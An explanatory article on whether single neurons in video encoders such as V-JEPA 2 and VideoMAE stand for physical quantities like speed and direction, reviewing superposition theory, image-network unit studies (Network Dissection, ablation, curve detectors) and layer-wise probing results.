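# Do neurons in video encoders match physical quantities, and how can the claim be tested?

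## What it would mean for a neuron to stand for a physical quantity

A video encoder is a neural network that turns a video clip into vectors, one for each small block of space and time. Other programs use those vectors to name the action in the clip, answer questions about it or plan a robot arm's movements. The vectors carry some physical information, such as how fast something moves and in which direction. The network gets no labels for these quantities during training, so it is not obvious how it represents them. A physics engine, which simulates moving objects in a video game, stores each quantity in a separate variable. An encoder might similarly have one neuron for speed and another for rightward motion. Or it might represent a ball's speed only in the joint activity of hundreds of neurons, each of which also responds to several other things.

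Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, studied this question in two families of encoder, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE, and favored distributed representation. They argue that the question matters in practice because a network with a distinct representation for each quantity could show scientists which variables govern a system they cannot yet simulate well, such as the climate.

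The idea that one cell stands for one thing is older than video encoders. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds only to one's grandmother, began as a joke among neuroscientists. The "Jennifer Aniston neuron", found in a human patient, also responded to Aniston's co-star Lisa Kudrow. Anyone who had shown the patient only pictures of Aniston would have missed this. A claim that a neuron stands for speed can be wrong in the same way, if the neuron also responds to something that wasn't tested.

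### From clip to tokens to layers

Both encoders cut a clip into blocks that span two frames and 16 by 16 pixels. "Token" refers to both a block and the vector that represents it. A clip of 16 frames at 224 by 224 pixels gives 8 × 14 × 14 = 1,568 tokens, and in the Large version of V-JEPA 2 each token is a vector of 1,024 numbers. Since a block spans two frames, a token can carry some information about motion from the start, namely what shifted within that square between the two frames.

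The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 24 in V-JEPA 2 Large. Each layer has two parts. The attention part lets every token draw information from the other tokens, across space and time. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) part processes each token separately. Both parts add their output to the token's running vector, called the residual stream. Networks with this design are called vision transformers.

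The two encoders differ in their training task. *VideoMAE* (Tong, Song and colleagues, 2022) hides 90 to 95 percent of the tokens and runs the encoder on the rest. A second network, the decoder, then rebuilds the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared error between the true and rebuilt pixels. The task is too easy if the hidden blocks are scattered at random, because a hidden block usually has a near copy in the next frame, so *VideoMAE* hides the same squares in every frame. A still object behind a hidden square then has no visible copy in any frame, but if a ball rolls from a visible square into a hidden one, the network can use its direction to help estimate where it is. *VideoMAE V2* (2023) scales up the same method, and Joseph and colleagues examined this version.

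V-JEPA 2 also learns by filling in what is missing, but it fills in vectors. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, write the quantity that training makes small as

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(E′(y))‖₁

Here y is the full clip, and x is the same clip with some tokens dropped. The encoder E turns x into vectors. The predictor P takes these vectors and learned markers Δ, which give the positions of the dropped tokens, and predicts the missing vectors. The target comes from E′, a copy of the encoder whose weights are a running average of E's weights. The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences, taken only over the dropped tokens. The sg means that training does not adjust the target to fit the prediction. Without sg and the running average, the encoder could get a perfect score by producing the same vector for every clip.

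Assran and colleagues argue that a target of this kind favours the predictable parts of a scene, such as the path of a moving object, over unpredictable details, such as the position of each leaf on a tree. A pixel target also rewards predicting the leaves. Neither loss contains a term for speed or direction, so if either encoder has a neuron for speed, that neuron formed because speed helped the encoder fill in the missing video.

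### One MLP block, and the neuron in it

Write h for a token's vector as it enters the MLP. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the block computes

m = φ(W_in h + b_in)

h_new = h + W_out m + b_out

W_in and W_out are matrices of learned weights, b_in and b_out are learned offsets, and φ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate by itself. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, define a neuron as one coordinate of m, and "neuron" or "unit" will have that meaning throughout. For neuron number c,

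m_c = φ(w_c · h + b_c)

where w_c is row c of W_in. The neuron's activation is large when the token's vector points along w_c, so w_c works as a template. Column c of W_out is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, in proportion to its activation.

The same neuron acts on every token, so it has 1,568 activations for a single clip. "The neuron's response to a ball rolling right" could therefore mean its activation at the ball, its average activation over the clip, or its highest activation in the clip.

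### Why features might line up with neurons

A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents, such as a left-facing curve, a dog's snout, or rightward motion. The usual working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the network represents several features at once by adding their directions. This assumption does not imply that a feature's direction should coincide with a single neuron.

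*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the nonlinearity to explain why a feature might align with a single neuron. If all the vectors in the residual stream were rotated by a fixed angle, and the weights that read from it undid the rotation, the network would compute exactly what it did before. The stream's individual coordinates are therefore arbitrary. This isn't true in the hidden layer of the MLP, because rotating a vector before ReLU and rotating it back afterward can change the result. ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if (1, −1) is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The paper calls a set of axes that affects the result in this way a privileged basis. A feature that lies along one of these axes passes through the nonlinearity without interference from features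 on the other axes, so training may favor putting it there.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, with an activation function that acts along axes other than the neuron axes. Bird then swept a narrow cone through the planes between those axes and counted how many activation vectors fell inside. After training, the vectors clustered around the activation function's axes and showed no preference for the ordinary neuron axes. Untrained networks had no such clusters. The tendency of activation vectors to align with neurons therefore seems to come from the activation function. However, the networks and images were tiny, and, as Bird acknowledges, a cluster of vectors near an axis does not establish that the axis has a single meaning.

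### Why they might not: three features in two neurons

The opposing consideration is a shortage of room. If a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, they cannot all have a neuron to themselves. Superposition is the storage of more features than neurons as overlapping directions, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a case small enough to work by hand. They use colours; the same numbers will do for three features of a video. Let two neurons store

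- rightward motion as (1, 0)
- stripes as (−0.5, 0.87)
- a shadow as (−0.5, −0.87)

The three directions sit 120 degrees apart, the widest equal spacing possible in a plane. The first neuron now changes with all three features and the second with both stripes and shadow, so neither stands for a single feature. Each feature can still be recovered by taking the dot product of the two activations with that feature's direction and applying ReLU. With rightward motion alone at strength 1, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. With motion and stripes both at strength 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readout gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which has the right two features active but at half their strength.

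When all three features are present, the two activations don't reveal which features are in the scene. All three at strength 1 sum to (0, 0), the same as an empty scene. Motion at 1 with stripes and shadow at 2/3 each gives (0.33, 0), and so does motion alone at 1/3. If at most two features are ever present together, each pair of activations corresponds to only one combination of features and strengths. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that each feature is absent most of the time. For larger networks with d neurons, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that if the feature directions are well spread, a readout of this form can identify any set of active features whose size is at most on the order of √d.

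Trained networks find such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 percent it stored all five as a pentagon. They add that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. The toy model also applies its ReLU at the readout and not to the two stored coordinates, so it lacks the nonlinearity that would favor the directions of individual neurons, and the triangle above would work just as well rotated by any angle.

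A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic, which neuroscientists call "mixed selectivity". *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) rightly distinguishes this from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. If two neurons store two features along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons are polysemantic even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Conversely, when two neurons store three features, the first neuron can still respond to only one feature while the second responds to the other two.

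### Speed, direction and acceleration

The velocity of a ball on a screen can be written as a pair of numbers (v_x, v_y), the pixels per frame it moves right and up. This is the Cartesian form. The polar form describes the same motion by speed, r = √(v_x² + v_y²), and direction, the angle θ of travel. A ball with velocity (3, 4) has speed 5 and moves at about 53 degrees above the horizontal. A ball with velocity (3, −4) has the same speed and v_x but moves downwards. Acceleration is the change in velocity per frame, and it can also be written in both forms. If the first ball's velocity becomes (3, 3) in the next frame, its acceleration is (0, −1), which has magnitude 1.

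The choice between Cartesian and polar forms of velocity matters for neurons because v_x = r cos θ, where r is speed and θ is direction. A neuron whose activation equalled v_x would match that quantity perfectly but would mix speed and direction. Joseph and colleagues therefore measure both forms, using synthetic clips of a single ball seen from above, in which they set the direction, speed and starting point separately.

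Direction is circular, so 359 degrees and 1 degree are neighbours. Any single activation that varies smoothly around the full circle has to take the same value for at least two directions. For example, a neuron with activation 1 + cos θ is most active when a ball moves right, but its activation is the same whether the ball moves diagonally up and right or diagonally down and right. One neuron could in principle stand for speed, but it takes at least two to stand for direction as a whole. A single neuron can at most stand for something like "moving right".

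### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The weakest claim is that a layer contains the quantity. The usual test is a linear probe. Researchers freeze the network, collect a layer's activations h for many clips, and fit a formula Wh + b that predicts the known speed. Joseph and colleagues average the activations over all tokens before fitting, and score the probe on clips they didn't use to fit it. The score, R², is 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of the true speeds' squared deviations from their mean. Suppose four balls have speeds 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the probe predicts 1.5, 2, 3 and 3.5. The squared errors sum to 0.5 and the squared deviations to 5, so R² is 0.9. A probe that always predicts the mean scores 0, and a bad probe can score below 0 on new clips.

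A second claim is that some neuron is tuned to the quantity, meaning that its activation varies systematically with the quantity, even if it also varies with other things. Joseph and colleagues report many neurons in V-JEPA 2 that are tuned to direction in this sense. A successful linear probe guarantees that at least one neuron correlates with the quantity, but the correlation can be so weak that a search for tuned neurons misses it. Suppose one neuron's activation is speed plus ten times brightness, and another's is ten times brightness alone, where speed and brightness are independent and have equal variance. The difference between the two activations is exactly speed, so a linear probe reaches an R² of 1, but speed accounts for only about 1 percent of the first neuron's variance (1 part in 101) and none of the second's.

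A neuron can also be specialised, which is a property of its incoming weights rather than its activity. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) calls a neuron specialised when its weights align with the features that matter for one part of the task. A neuron can be tuned to a quantity without being specialised. If the template w_c gives equal weight to rightward motion, stripes, shadow and a corner, the neuron's activation rises when something moves right, but the cosine between its template and the motion direction is only 0.5. Calling a neuron specialised requires a list of the true features. Abedsoltan and colleagues have one because they created the data themselves, but no such list exists for a video encoder.

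The strongest claim is that a neuron is monosemantic, meaning that one feature accounts for almost all of its activation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of a neuron for "blue" that is strongly active at the word "blue", is near zero everywhere else, and moves the network's output towards or away from blue things when someone changes it. The last condition, that the network uses the neuron, goes beyond monosemanticity, because a neuron could respond to only one thing and have no effect downstream.

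Abedsoltan and colleagues find that a neuron can be specialised without being monosemantic, and two made-up neurons show how. Suppose each clip shows either a ball or a car. Let "ball" be 1 for a ball and 0 for a car, and let v be the rightward speed. Both neurons put all their weight on these two inputs, which are the ones that matter for balls moving right, so both count as fully specialised.

| Input | ReLU(ball + v − 1) | ReLU(5 × ball + v − 5) |
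|---|---|---|
| Ball, v = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ball, v = 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Car, v = 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Car, v = 3 | 2 | 0 |

At these speeds, the second neuron responds only to balls. The first also responds to a fast car, and more strongly than to a slow ball. No experiment that used only clips of balls could distinguish the two neurons.

### Monosemantic at what level of detail?

One could argue that the first neuron is nearly monosemantic if the feature is the rightward motion of any object. This argument has some merit, because whether a neuron counts as monosemantic depends on how finely the features are divided, as well as on the inputs and the procedure. For example, a neuron that responds to both cats and dogs is monosemantic if the feature is "mammal" but polysemantic if each species is a separate feature.

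With motion, the level of detail in the feature list can mislead in both directions. A neuron that is active for every ball moving right, at any speed, and silent otherwise is monosemantic for "moving right". On a finer list, with separate entries for "moving right slowly" and "moving right fast", it responds to two features. A second neuron, active only when the ball moves right fast, is monosemantic on the finer list but mixes two features on a list whose entries are speed and direction. If every ball in the test clips is fast, the two neurons look identical.

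When a quantity is continuous, we also have to consider how wide a range of its values a neuron responds to. The clips of Joseph and colleagues have eight directions, 45 degrees apart. A neuron with activation 1 + cos θ, where θ is the angle between the ball's direction and rightward, gives 2 for a ball moving right, 1.71 at 45 degrees to either side, 1 for straight up or down, 0.29 at 135 degrees, and 0 only for a ball moving left. This neuron responds to seven of the eight directions if we count each as a separate feature, even though the single feature cos θ fully accounts for its activation.

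If any function a neuron computes counted as a feature, every neuron would be monosemantic by definition. Elhage and colleagues reject that definition because "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" does not, though they admit they aren't sure of any definition. Features also can't be limited to familiar concepts, since a network may rely on properties people have no word for. A claim about a speed neuron therefore has content only if whoever makes it specifies the feature, how finely it is defined, and the set of clips before looking at the activations.

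## How claims about single units fared in image networks

Several of the tests that researchers now apply to neurons in video encoders come from a dispute about image classifiers that ran from about 2013 to 2021. The networks in that dispute, such as AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, are convolutional, and most of them learned from human labels to name the object or scene in a photograph. Findings about their units don't automatically carry over to V-JEPA 2. The dispute is still a good guide to which kinds of evidence hold up, because people made confident claims about those units and others checked them.

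A convolutional layer applies a set of small filters at every position of an image. In this literature, "unit" usually means one filter, and the filter's outputs across all positions form a grid called the unit's activation map. The nearest counterpart in a video encoder is the MLP neuron, which has one output per token instead of one per position.

### Random directions that look meaningful

In the early 2010s, researchers often looked at the images that activated a unit most to find out what it responded to. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, applied the same method to random directions in a layer's activation space. If a(x) is the vector of a layer's activations on image x, the activation of unit i is the dot product a(x) · e_i, where e_i has a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. They replaced e_i with a random vector v and selected the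 held-out images with the largest a(x) · v.

Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single units are no better than random directions for studying what a layer represents. On handwritten digits, the images that produced the highest values for one unit were almost all 2s, and so were those with the highest values along one random direction. In AlexNet, tested with photographs, the top images for random directions also seemed to have as much in common as those for single units.

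Szegedy and colleagues' evidence on this point was rows of pictures that they judged by eye, without a score. They acknowledged that such an analysis doesn't explain how the network behaves on the rest of its inputs. Random directions might also look meaningful simply because a trained network tends to give similar images similar activation vectors, so the images furthest along almost any direction will tend to resemble each other.

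### Network Dissection and the random-rotation control

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgement by eye with a number. They assembled a collection of images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes, and most of the labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers. They then ran every image through the network and, for each unit, found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in the collection. After enlarging the activation map to the size of the image, they counted a pixel as "on" if the activation there was above the threshold. The score compares the "on" pixels with the pixels that carry the label for a concept, over the whole collection:

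IoU = (pixels that are on and labelled) / (pixels that are on, labelled or both)

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its intersection over union (IoU) for that concept is above 0.04, and it is labeled with its best-scoring concept. A layer's score is the number of different concepts for which it has a detector.

The IoU threshold of 0.04 is low. Suppose a unit is on at 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,500, and the two overlap at 100. The IoU is 100/2,400, or 0.042, so the unit passes as a lamp detector even though 90 percent of its "on" pixels lie outside any lamp and it misses 93 percent of the lamp pixels. Part of the mismatch may only be because the activation map is too coarse to follow an outline. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. Human raters who looked at the strongest responses of units in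 AlexNet's last convolutional layer accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels, compared with 91 percent of labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted only 37 percent of the automatic labels.

Bau and colleagues used the score to test the claim about random directions. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes and multiplied their activations by a random rotation matrix. This gave 256 new coordinates, each a random mixture of all the old ones. If most directions lined up with some concept, the new coordinates should have matched about as many concepts as the units did, but they matched 80 percent fewer. With partial rotations, the number of matched concepts fell gradually as the angle grew.

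The rotation destroys no information, because the next layer could undo it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, checked this by retraining the layers above. Accuracy reached 51.9 percent on the original activations and 51.7 percent on the rotated ones. A linear probe would also perform about equally well on both sets of activations. But when they repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one for scenes and one for objects, the number of detectors dropped in both.

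The longer paper also helps to explain how Szegedy and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a rotated direction looked highly consistent, and only the IoU over the whole collection showed a worse match. Szegedy and colleagues seem to have described the top images correctly but, at least for this kind of layer, wrongly inferred that single units are no more meaningful than other directions.

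The control is still weak, because a random direction in a space of 256 units mixes nearly all of them. A direction that combined just three units might match a concept better than any single unit does. The method also records only the best label for each unit, even if the unit responds to other things too. Zhou and colleagues show one GoogLeNet unit that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. Network Dissection therefore shows that many units are tuned to a nameable concept, and that units are tuned this way more often than random directions are, but it doesn't show that any unit is monosemantic.

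### The class selectivity index, and removing units one at a time

A unit can match a concept without making any difference to the network's output. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the units that seem most meaningful are also the ones the network depends on. They measured meaning with a class selectivity index, borrowed from neuroscience:

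selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation over all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for the other classes scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The score is 0 when the unit's average is the same for every class and 1 when only one class activates it.

Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time, setting each one's activation to zero for every input, and measured how much the network's test loss rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers produced most of that negative correlation,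 and later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues warned that explaining a network through its most selective units may be misleading.

The experiment is weak evidence about features that aren't classes. In CIFAR-10, four of the classes are vehicles and six are animals. A perfect vehicle detector, with activation 1 for every vehicle and 0 for every animal, would have μ_max = 1 and μ_rest = 3/9, and a selectivity of only 0.5. With many classes, the index can be too high. If a unit in a network with 1,000 classes responds equally to ten unrelated ones and to nothing else, μ_rest is 9/999 and the selectivity is 0.98, although the unit is polysemantic. A unit that responded only to objects facing left would score about 0 if every class faced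 left equally often. Speed and direction of motion are features of this last kind. Morcos and colleagues wrote that they had not measured selectivity for features and didn't know whether the result would extend to it.

### Replies that looked at single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the ablations and agreed that removing any one unit barely changes overall accuracy, but they objected to relying on that average. In an AlexNet trained to classify 365 kinds of scene, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. For more than half of the units in the same layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing more selective units did more damage to the class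 most affected, though selectivity didn't predict the damage to overall accuracy.

The largest of 365 drops will be fairly large by chance alone, so this result needs a control. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer at random and ablated the rotated directions instead. The largest drop was smaller than when they removed real units. Ablation therefore supports the finding from Network Dissection that the units are more specific than random directions.

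Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended this to groups of units in VGG-16. They tested the network on telling ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. The four most important of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units left in the layer | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
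|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Bau and colleagues chose the important units on training images and measured the loss of accuracy on other images, so the effect isn't an artefact of the selection. Across all 365 classes, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0 percent, close to chance.

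This contradicts the strong reading of the earlier result, that selective units hardly matter. It doesn't support the idea of one unit per class, since the network relies on about 20 units to recognize "ski resort". Bau and colleagues also found that the units that best match a concept tend to be important for many classes. A snow unit helps the network recognize several kinds of scene, so it can be only modestly selective for any one of them. The code can therefore look local for snow but distributed for ski resorts.

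Similar tests used a network that generates pictures, where the effect of a change is visible. Removing 20 units associated with trees from a generator of outdoor church scenes erased more than half of the tree pixels and left other objects intact. Switching on 20 units associated with doors added a door where there had been a window, but not in the sky or on a tree. The units influence the picture, but their effect depends on the other activations.

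### Training networks to have fewer selective units

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, set out to avoid two weaknesses of ablation. First, if several units carry the same property, removing one does little harm even when the property is essential. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found such redundancy. Second, the rest of the network developed with the unit in place, so removing it can't show whether the network needed to learn such a unit.

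Leavitt and Morcos changed the training loss instead, to

loss = classification loss − α × (average class selectivity of the units)

Training penalizes selectivity when α is negative and rewards it when α is positive. In ResNet18, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, setting α to −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 percent. At α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as at α = 0. A smaller network trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2 percent in accuracy when its average selectivity fell by a factor of about 20. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength tested, and ResNet18 fell to about 25 percent at α = 5.

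Training against selectivity in single units could in principle have just rotated the network's code, making combinations of units as selective as single units had been. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the linear combinations of units with the highest selectivity. Those scores fell too, which suggests that training had reduced selectivity in general. In the last two convolutional layers, though, the scores hardly changed with α, so there the selectivity may have moved from single units to combinations of them.

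Image classifiers can therefore do well without class-selective units, but this does not show what ordinary networks do. Similarly, a video encoder might have a speed neuron that it could easily have done without. Later results were more mixed. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class selectivity matters for learning in the early epochs, the first passes through the training data. It also describes a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos, in which lower selectivity made networks more robust to natural disturbances of the image, while higher selectivity made them more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause errors.

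### Measures that disagree about the same unit

Part of the disagreement arose because people used one word for several measurements. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied the competing measures to the same units. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded units from its last three hidden layers. One measure was precision, the share of a unit's 60 most activating images that come from one class. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if this share was above 0.75. Another was essentially the class selectivity index. Gale and colleagues compared these with two measures used for medical tests, the hit rate (the share of a class's images that activate the unit above a threshold) and the false-alarm rate (the share of all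 other images that do).

A unit can have high precision on its top images and still be a poor detector across the full dataset. Suppose that 50 of a hypothetical unit's top 60 images show lamps, a precision of 0.83. The dataset has 700,000 images, of which 1,000 show lamps. At the best threshold, the unit responds to 600 of the lamp images and 10 percent of the others. It then misses 40 percent of the lamp images, and fewer than 1 in 100 of the roughly 70,500 images above the threshold show a lamp.

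Gale and colleagues found that two measures, precision and class selectivity, gave misleadingly high estimates of how selective units were. The most selective units had a low hit rate, a high false-alarm rate or both. The same was true of units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that others had described as object detectors. No unit was nearly as selective as the "grandmother cells" of some recurrent networks, which respond more strongly to every member of a category than to any non-member.

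Gale and colleagues scored AlexNet's units against whole object classes, so a unit that detected wheels cleanly would look like a poor truck detector. This objection doesn't apply to units whose supposed concept is itself a class. The airplane unit of Bau and colleagues is one of their best examples. At a fixed threshold, it separates airplanes from other ImageNet objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 percent, the average of its success rates on the two groups. If its error rate is the same for both groups, it is active for 14.4 percent of images without an airplane. Only two of the 1,000 classes are airplanes, so about 1 in 85 of the images that activate it above the threshold would show one. "Airplane detector" is a reasonable name for what the unit responds to most strongly, but it poorly describes most of the images that activate it.

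### Curve detectors

The most careful case for clean single units concerns curves, which are much simpler than airplanes. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined a group of units in InceptionV1 (another name for GoogLeNet), each of which responds to curves in a certain orientation. Cammarata and colleagues claimed that the group covers all orientations and that none of its units are polysemantic. These units are the closest precedent for a family of video neurons that respond to different directions of motion.

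One kind of evidence is the tuning curve, a plot of a neuron's response against one property of the input. Cammarata and colleagues drew artificial curves and measured the responses as they changed the orientation. Artificial curves let researchers change the radius or the orientation and leave everything else alone, which photographs rarely allow. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* uses the same technique and describes units that respond where fine detail meets a smooth area, even if there is no object boundary there. Such places often do lie at the edge of an object, so a researcher relying on photographs could easily conclude that the units detect object boundaries.

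A tuning curve covers only the stimuli that researchers drew, so a neuron could have a perfect peak at one orientation and also respond to dog faces. Cammarata and colleagues therefore sampled real images across a unit's range of activation, from weak to strong, and classified what each one showed. Weak activations came from images of edges, angles and other things that partly resemble a curve, and the team saw these responses as a natural by-product of how the network detects curves. They also visualised which parts of an image caused the activation. They concluded that any second function would have to be rare, which is about as much as a finite sample of images can establish.

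The last kind of evidence comes from the weights. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the same project worked out from InceptionV1's weights how its layers build a curve detector, then set the weights of a new, untrained network by hand to detect curves the same way. The hand-set neurons responded to artificial curves much as the trained ones did, across a range of radii and orientations. If the explanation had left out something important about how the network detects curves, the responses should have differed. But a comparison on artificial curves can't show how the trained neurons respond to other things, so it supports the account of how they detect curves more than the claim that they respond only to curves.

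Later work found that the known family of curve detectors was incomplete. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Some of those directions were curve detectors for orientations that fell between those of the known neurons. Others split polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. Even in this favourable case, a search confined to single neurons had missed some curve features because no neuron was dedicated to them.

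Curve detectors also show that a representation can be both monosemantic and distributed. Each neuron can respond almost exclusively to curves at about one angle, while the family as a whole represents angle as a continuous quantity. The same could hold for direction of motion. But a curve's orientation is present in a single still image, whereas direction of motion exists only across frames, so a neuron that seems to respond to direction could more easily be responding to position or appearance.

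### Why the top of the range misleads

Looking only at the strongest responses has now failed twice, with the random directions of Szegedy and colleagues and with the precision scores. The clearest demonstration of the problem comes from BERT, a language model that turns sentences into vectors. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) chose neurons from the model's final layer and read the sentences that activated each one most. They then did the same for those neurons with a different collection of text.

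In one collection, the top sentences for neuron 221 seemed to be about the meanings of song titles. Among 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset built on Wikipedia, the top sentences had nothing to do with song titles. Elsewhere, they seemed to be about historical events, or perhaps to begin with a date. Many neurons likewise showed a consistent pattern within each collection but different patterns across collections.

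*Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, lists the three causes that Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed. First, each dataset has its own peculiarities and covers only a small part of the range of possible sentences. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be alike. Third, annotators sometimes misjudge what a set of sentences has in common.

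The same problem can arise for motion. Suppose a neuron's activation equals rightward speed plus 5 × stripes, where "stripes" runs from 0 to 1. In clips of plain balls with speeds up to 10, the clips that activate it most all show something moving right fast. In street scenes where nothing moves faster than 1, they all show something striped. Someone with only one of these collections would label the neuron as detecting either fast rightward motion or stripes, depending on the collection. Sampling the whole range of activation, as Cammarata and colleagues did, helps detect false alarms within a collection, but someone who started with plain balls would discover the response to stripes only by changing collections.

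### Do larger models have cleaner units?

If neurons are polysemantic because a network has too few of them, larger networks might have cleaner units. Early evidence mildly supported this. Zhou and colleagues widened the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 units and found detectors for many more concepts, though widening it to 1,024 or 2,048 added little. Deeper architectures also had more detectors. But as Morcos and colleagues pointed out, a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. When Zhou and colleagues divided the counts by the number of units, the ranking of architectures changed and VGG ranked first.

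*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports a large perception experiment on nine vision models, which measured how well the two most common ways of explaining a unit work for human participants. Neither larger models nor larger training sets improved interpretability, and the newest models appeared even less interpretable than the older architectures.

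Tests with human raters measure how well people understand a unit through a particular kind of explanation, not whether the unit has one meaning. The kind of explanation affects the scores. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models rated generated images for the same 100 sparse autoencoder features without knowing which method had made them, and every group of raters scored one method highest. An average over units can also hide differences between them. Dravid and colleagues (2026) report that different populations of neurons diverge in selectivity as networks grow.

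A video encoder's training task may matter more than its size. Zhou and colleagues also dissected networks trained without human labels on tasks such as ordering video frames, tracking objects through a clip or colouring grey pictures. These networks had many texture detectors and few object detectors. The colouring network, which received only grey images, had almost no units for colour. Zhou and colleagues took this as a sign that units come to represent whatever the task requires. If so, the training tasks of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE should favour representing motion, though not necessarily in single units.

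## Which physical quantities can be read from video encoders

A neuron can represent speed or direction only if its layer carries that quantity in some form. Joseph and colleagues looked for such quantities in V-JEPA 2 (Large, Huge and Giant) and VideoMAE-v2 Giant by fitting a linear probe to the token-averaged residual stream at every layer. They used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the clips serves once as the test set for a probe fitted on the other four. Averaging can hide what individual tokens carry, so they also trained attentive probes, small networks that take in the tokens separately and learn how much weight to give each one.

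### The Physics Emergence Zone

The first test used IntPhys, a collection of matched pairs of video clips. One clip in each pair is physically possible. In the other, an object appears from nowhere or vanishes, changes shape (such as from a cube to a cone), or reverses its path. The probe has to classify each clip as possible or impossible. It can't do this from colours and textures, because the two clips differ only at a single "breakpoint" frame.

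In the early layers of V-JEPA 2, accuracy stayed near chance (50 percent). About one third of the way through the network, it rose sharply to between 85 and 95 percent. The rise occurred in all three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and for all three kinds of violation. Joseph and colleagues call this depth the Physics Emergence Zone. In the Large version, it is around layer 8 of 24. VideoMAE-v2 Giant showed a similar rise, but the smaller versions of VideoMAE-v2 didn't show it reliably.

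Accuracy peaked in the middle third of the encoder and then declined towards the output. To see whether this mattered for a more practical task, Joseph and colleagues trained a new V-JEPA 2 predictor on each layer's activations and tested how well its prediction error on the next frames separated possible from impossible clips. The middle layers again gave the best results. But the predictor also did well on layer 0, where the linear probe had failed, probably because the predictor could compute what that layer hadn't. Success with a more powerful readout therefore reveals less about the encoder.

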